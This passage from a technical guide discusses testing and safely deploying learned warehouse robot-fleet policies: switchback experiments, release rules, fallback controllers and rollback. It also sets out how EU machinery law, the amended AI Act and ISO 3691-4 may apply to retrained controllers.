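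The usual remedy is to leave the first part of each block out of the analysis, but in this example leaving out the first hour or two would not be enough. Longer blocks help, especially if each one ends in a quiet period when the backlog clears, but they leave fewer blocks to compare. *Spectral Design of Random-Duration Switchbacks* (2026) describes the central trade-off as one between frequent switching, which keeps the two treatments balanced over time, and longer blocks, which let earlier effects fade.

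An eight-hour block might contain 9,600 orders, but they are all assigned to a policy together, so counting orders instead of blocks would make the test look far more precise than it is. *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (2026) makes this point and shows that a test's power depends on the block length and on how much of each block the analyst excludes. It also provides a test for carry-over and another for anticipation, which would occur if, for example, a supervisor who knew that the new policy started at two o'clock cleared the aisles beforehand.

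A coin toss should decide which policy runs first in each pair of similar blocks, such as two successive Monday mornings. Otherwise one policy may get more than its share of easy shifts. Switchbacks suit decisions whose effects fade within hours, such as priority, dispatching and release, but not storage decisions, because the harm from a bad choice may appear only weeks later, when the other policy is running.

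### The release rule

The team should write down the conditions for release before the test starts. If it compares many KPIs afterwards, some may differ by chance alone, as with the input tests described earlier. A rule for a routine update might read:

- Throughput in saturated hours is at most 3% below the old policy's, with 95% confidence.
- The 95th percentile of lead time rises by no more than 5%, and the robot time lost to deadlocks and the number of manual interventions by no more than 10% each. The pace at every picking station stays below its fixed maximum.
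- The site's operations manager, whom the rule names along with a deputy, decides on the release and records the reasons.

The limit on deadlocks can detect only a large increase. At four deadlocks a day, each policy would have about 130 during a 65-day switchback. If the new policy caused 20% more, it would have about 156, and a test at the 5% level would miss the difference about two times in three. The replayed deadlock cases therefore remain important even after a long live test.

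The person who approves a release should be responsible for the warehouse floor and should not have trained the policy. For safety-critical systems, Hodge and colleagues call for independent testers to verify a model before deployment, and for an update strategy that sets out how to respond to each monitoring alert. Most warehouse policies are less critical, but an independent check takes little effort. Stopping a trial should require less authority than approving a release, so that a shift supervisor who sees aisles filling up can end it at once.

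### Fallback within seconds

A fallback controller is a simpler, tested controller that takes over when the learned one is distrusted. The hand-written rules that the policy replaced are a natural choice. The software should switch to them automatically when:

- the policy gives no valid answer within, say, one second
- important inputs freeze or go missing
- the rule checks block far more actions than usual
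- several deadlocks occur within a few minutes

Staff also need a button that switches control to the simpler fallback controller. The fallback should need as few inputs as possible, because it offers no protection if it depends on the same broken data feed as the learned policy. High demand alone is a poor reason to switch, because the fallback will probably handle it less well.

The switch happens while hundreds of robots are moving, and a careless handover can itself cause a jam. A sound one has four steps:

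1. The fleet manager stops accepting the policy's commands. If every command includes the number of the controller that sent it, the fleet manager can also reject those that arrive late.
2. Robots finish the move they have started and wait at the next point where they block nobody.
3. The fallback reads the current state from the fleet manager, including which robot holds which tote and which path segments each has reserved.
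4. Loaded robots keep their jobs, and the fallback reassigns only the jobs that no robot has started.

The third step matters most. Suppose robot A is about to enter a single-lane segment it has reserved. If the fallback starts with an empty list of reservations, it may send robot B into the segment from the other end. The robots' scanners will prevent a collision, but the two robots will be deadlocked.

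Operators may also have to slow the release of new orders to a rate the fallback can handle, or the aisles will fill up.

### Damping and practice

Without damping, the site can switch back and forth between the policy and the fallback. The policy causes a jam, the fallback clears it, the alarm stops, the policy returns and the jam builds up again. If 1,000 robots each lose half a minute per switch and the site switches every ten minutes, the fleet loses 3,000 robot-minutes an hour, or 5% of its time.

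The condition for returning to the policy should be stricter than the condition for switching to the fallback controller. For example, the fallback could take over after three deadlocks in ten minutes and hand back control only after 30 minutes without one. After a second takeover in the same shift, it should stay in control until an engineer has found the cause.

A fallback that nobody uses will slowly stop working. Its map may still include a rack that the site removed in spring, or the fleet may have grown from 80 robots to 120. Staff also forget what to do. Running the fallback for an hour a week helps guard against these problems and loses few orders. If it completes 10% fewer orders during that hour, a site that never closes loses about 0.06% of its weekly orders. Some of those hours should be busy ones, since a real failure is more likely under load.

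### Rollback to an earlier policy

Fallback protects the warehouse floor within seconds, before anyone knows what went wrong, and can keep running while engineers prepare a rollback. Rollback, which may take minutes or hours, reinstalls an earlier learned policy after a person has concluded that the new one is worse.

An earlier policy works only with the inputs it was trained on, so engineers should store each version with its map, input software and settings, and check that it still starts. If the warehouse layout has changed since the old policy was trained, that policy may do worse than the one it replaces, and staying on the fallback is safer.

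Rollback also can't undo what the bad policy has done. If the policy put popular products in distant slots for two weeks, trips will stay long until robots move the totes back.

### Self-evolving behaviour in EU machinery law

A retrained policy can also raise legal questions. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), replaces the Machinery Directive from 20 January 2027, according to a Northern Ireland Assembly document.

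The strictest rules cover machine-learning systems that have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" and also ensure a safety function. Part A of Annex I of the Regulation lists these systems. The Machinery Expert Group (2026) noted in its draft minutes that the manufacturer of any product in Part A must involve a notified body, an independent organisation authorised to check conformity. A policy that only ranks robots at crossings, while separate scanners and brakes protect people, does not ensure a safety function, so it falls outside this category even if it keeps learning.

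The meaning of "self-evolving" is less clear. In ordinary language, the term fits a policy that changes itself during operation better than a frozen one that engineers retrain and install. But the certification company Intertek (2025) notes that the Regulation does not define the term technically, and warns that it may cover far more than technologists expect. The European Commission is writing a non-binding guide. By November 2026 it had released four chapters, but the parts on AI safety functions and autonomous mobile machines were unfinished, according to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*.

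Annex III sets some requirements for self-evolving control systems without mentioning safety functions. Such a system must keep the machine within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at all times. A whole fleet may count as one machine, because the definition includes machines that "function as an integral whole". An operator who lets a traffic policy learn during live operation should therefore assume that these requirements apply.

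Annex III also requires, where relevant, that a supervisor be able to stop an autonomous mobile machine remotely, and that the machine be unable to run when this supervisory function is off. This function has to keep working when the fallback takes over. The annex's ergonomic principles include "avoiding a machine-determined work rate", which is relevant to any policy that sets the pace at a picking station.

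### Substantial modification

A retrained policy is a digital change to a machine already in use. The Machinery Regulation treats such a change as a substantial modification only if all of the following are true:

- The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
- It affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
- The site therefore needs new guards or protective devices that require changes to the safety control system, or extra measures for stability or mechanical strength.

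Anyone who makes a substantial modification in the course of business takes on the manufacturer's obligations for the affected machinery, including a new conformity assessment. Most retrained traffic policies will not count as substantial modifications, because they change the order in which robots move but not the protective devices.

The operator can reduce the remaining doubt when buying the fleet by asking the supplier to include retraining in the manufacturer's risk assessment, with limits on speed, loads and travel areas that every later policy must stay within. According to the Regulation's recitals, that assessment should cover software updates foreseen when the machine goes on the market.

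### The amended AI Act

The European Union (2026) amended its AI Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI. Under the amended Act, AI used solely for non-safety purposes such as performance optimisation or efficiency is not a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. Most dispatching and priority policies fit that exemption, but it is less certain whether it covers a policy that chooses every move and has to avoid collisions itself, as in Müller's experiments.

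The Omnibus also exempted machinery from direct application of the Act's high-risk requirements. The Commission must instead add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that this change came at short notice and was contentious for a long time. Eurogip's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* concludes that manufacturers will in principle not need a separate conformity assessment under the AI Act. Until the Commission acts, the exact requirements for a learned safety function will remain unknown.

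A controller can also become high-risk through its effect on workers. The AI Act separately lists as high-risk those systems that allocate tasks according to workers' individual behaviour or monitor their performance, among other uses. The requirements for that list apply from 2 December 2027. A dispatcher that learns to send more totes to the fastest pickers could fall under those requirements, even if it has no role in machine safety.

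### ISO 3691-4 and typical cases

ISO 3691-4, revised in 2023, is the international safety standard for driverless industrial trucks. It covers matters such as braking, speed control, detecting people and preparing the areas where trucks run, but not how well software chooses routes. A retrained policy does not change a site's compliance as long as the trucks keep to the same areas, speeds and loads. If the policy starts sending trucks through a passage where a person has no room to step aside, the site has to reassess that passage.

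The table applies the three sets of rules to typical cases. The entries are interpretations of the texts, because no court or authority appears to have ruled on a retrained fleet controller.

| Change | Likely treatment |
|---|---|
| Engineers install a frozen policy that ranks robots differently; areas, speeds and scanners stay the same | No substantial modification, no safety component and no new check under ISO 3691-4 |
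| The same policy keeps learning during operation | No notified body, but the requirements for self-evolving control systems probably apply |
| A policy that keeps learning decides when robots slow down for people | Safety function; the manufacturer needs a notified body |
| A new policy uses an aisle where people walk, and the site has to add scanners and change the safety control system | Substantial modification, unless the manufacturer planned for it; the aisle also needs reassessment under ISO 3691-4 |

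Operators can stay in the first row by enforcing travel areas and speed limits in the fleet manager and on the robots, where retraining cannot change them.
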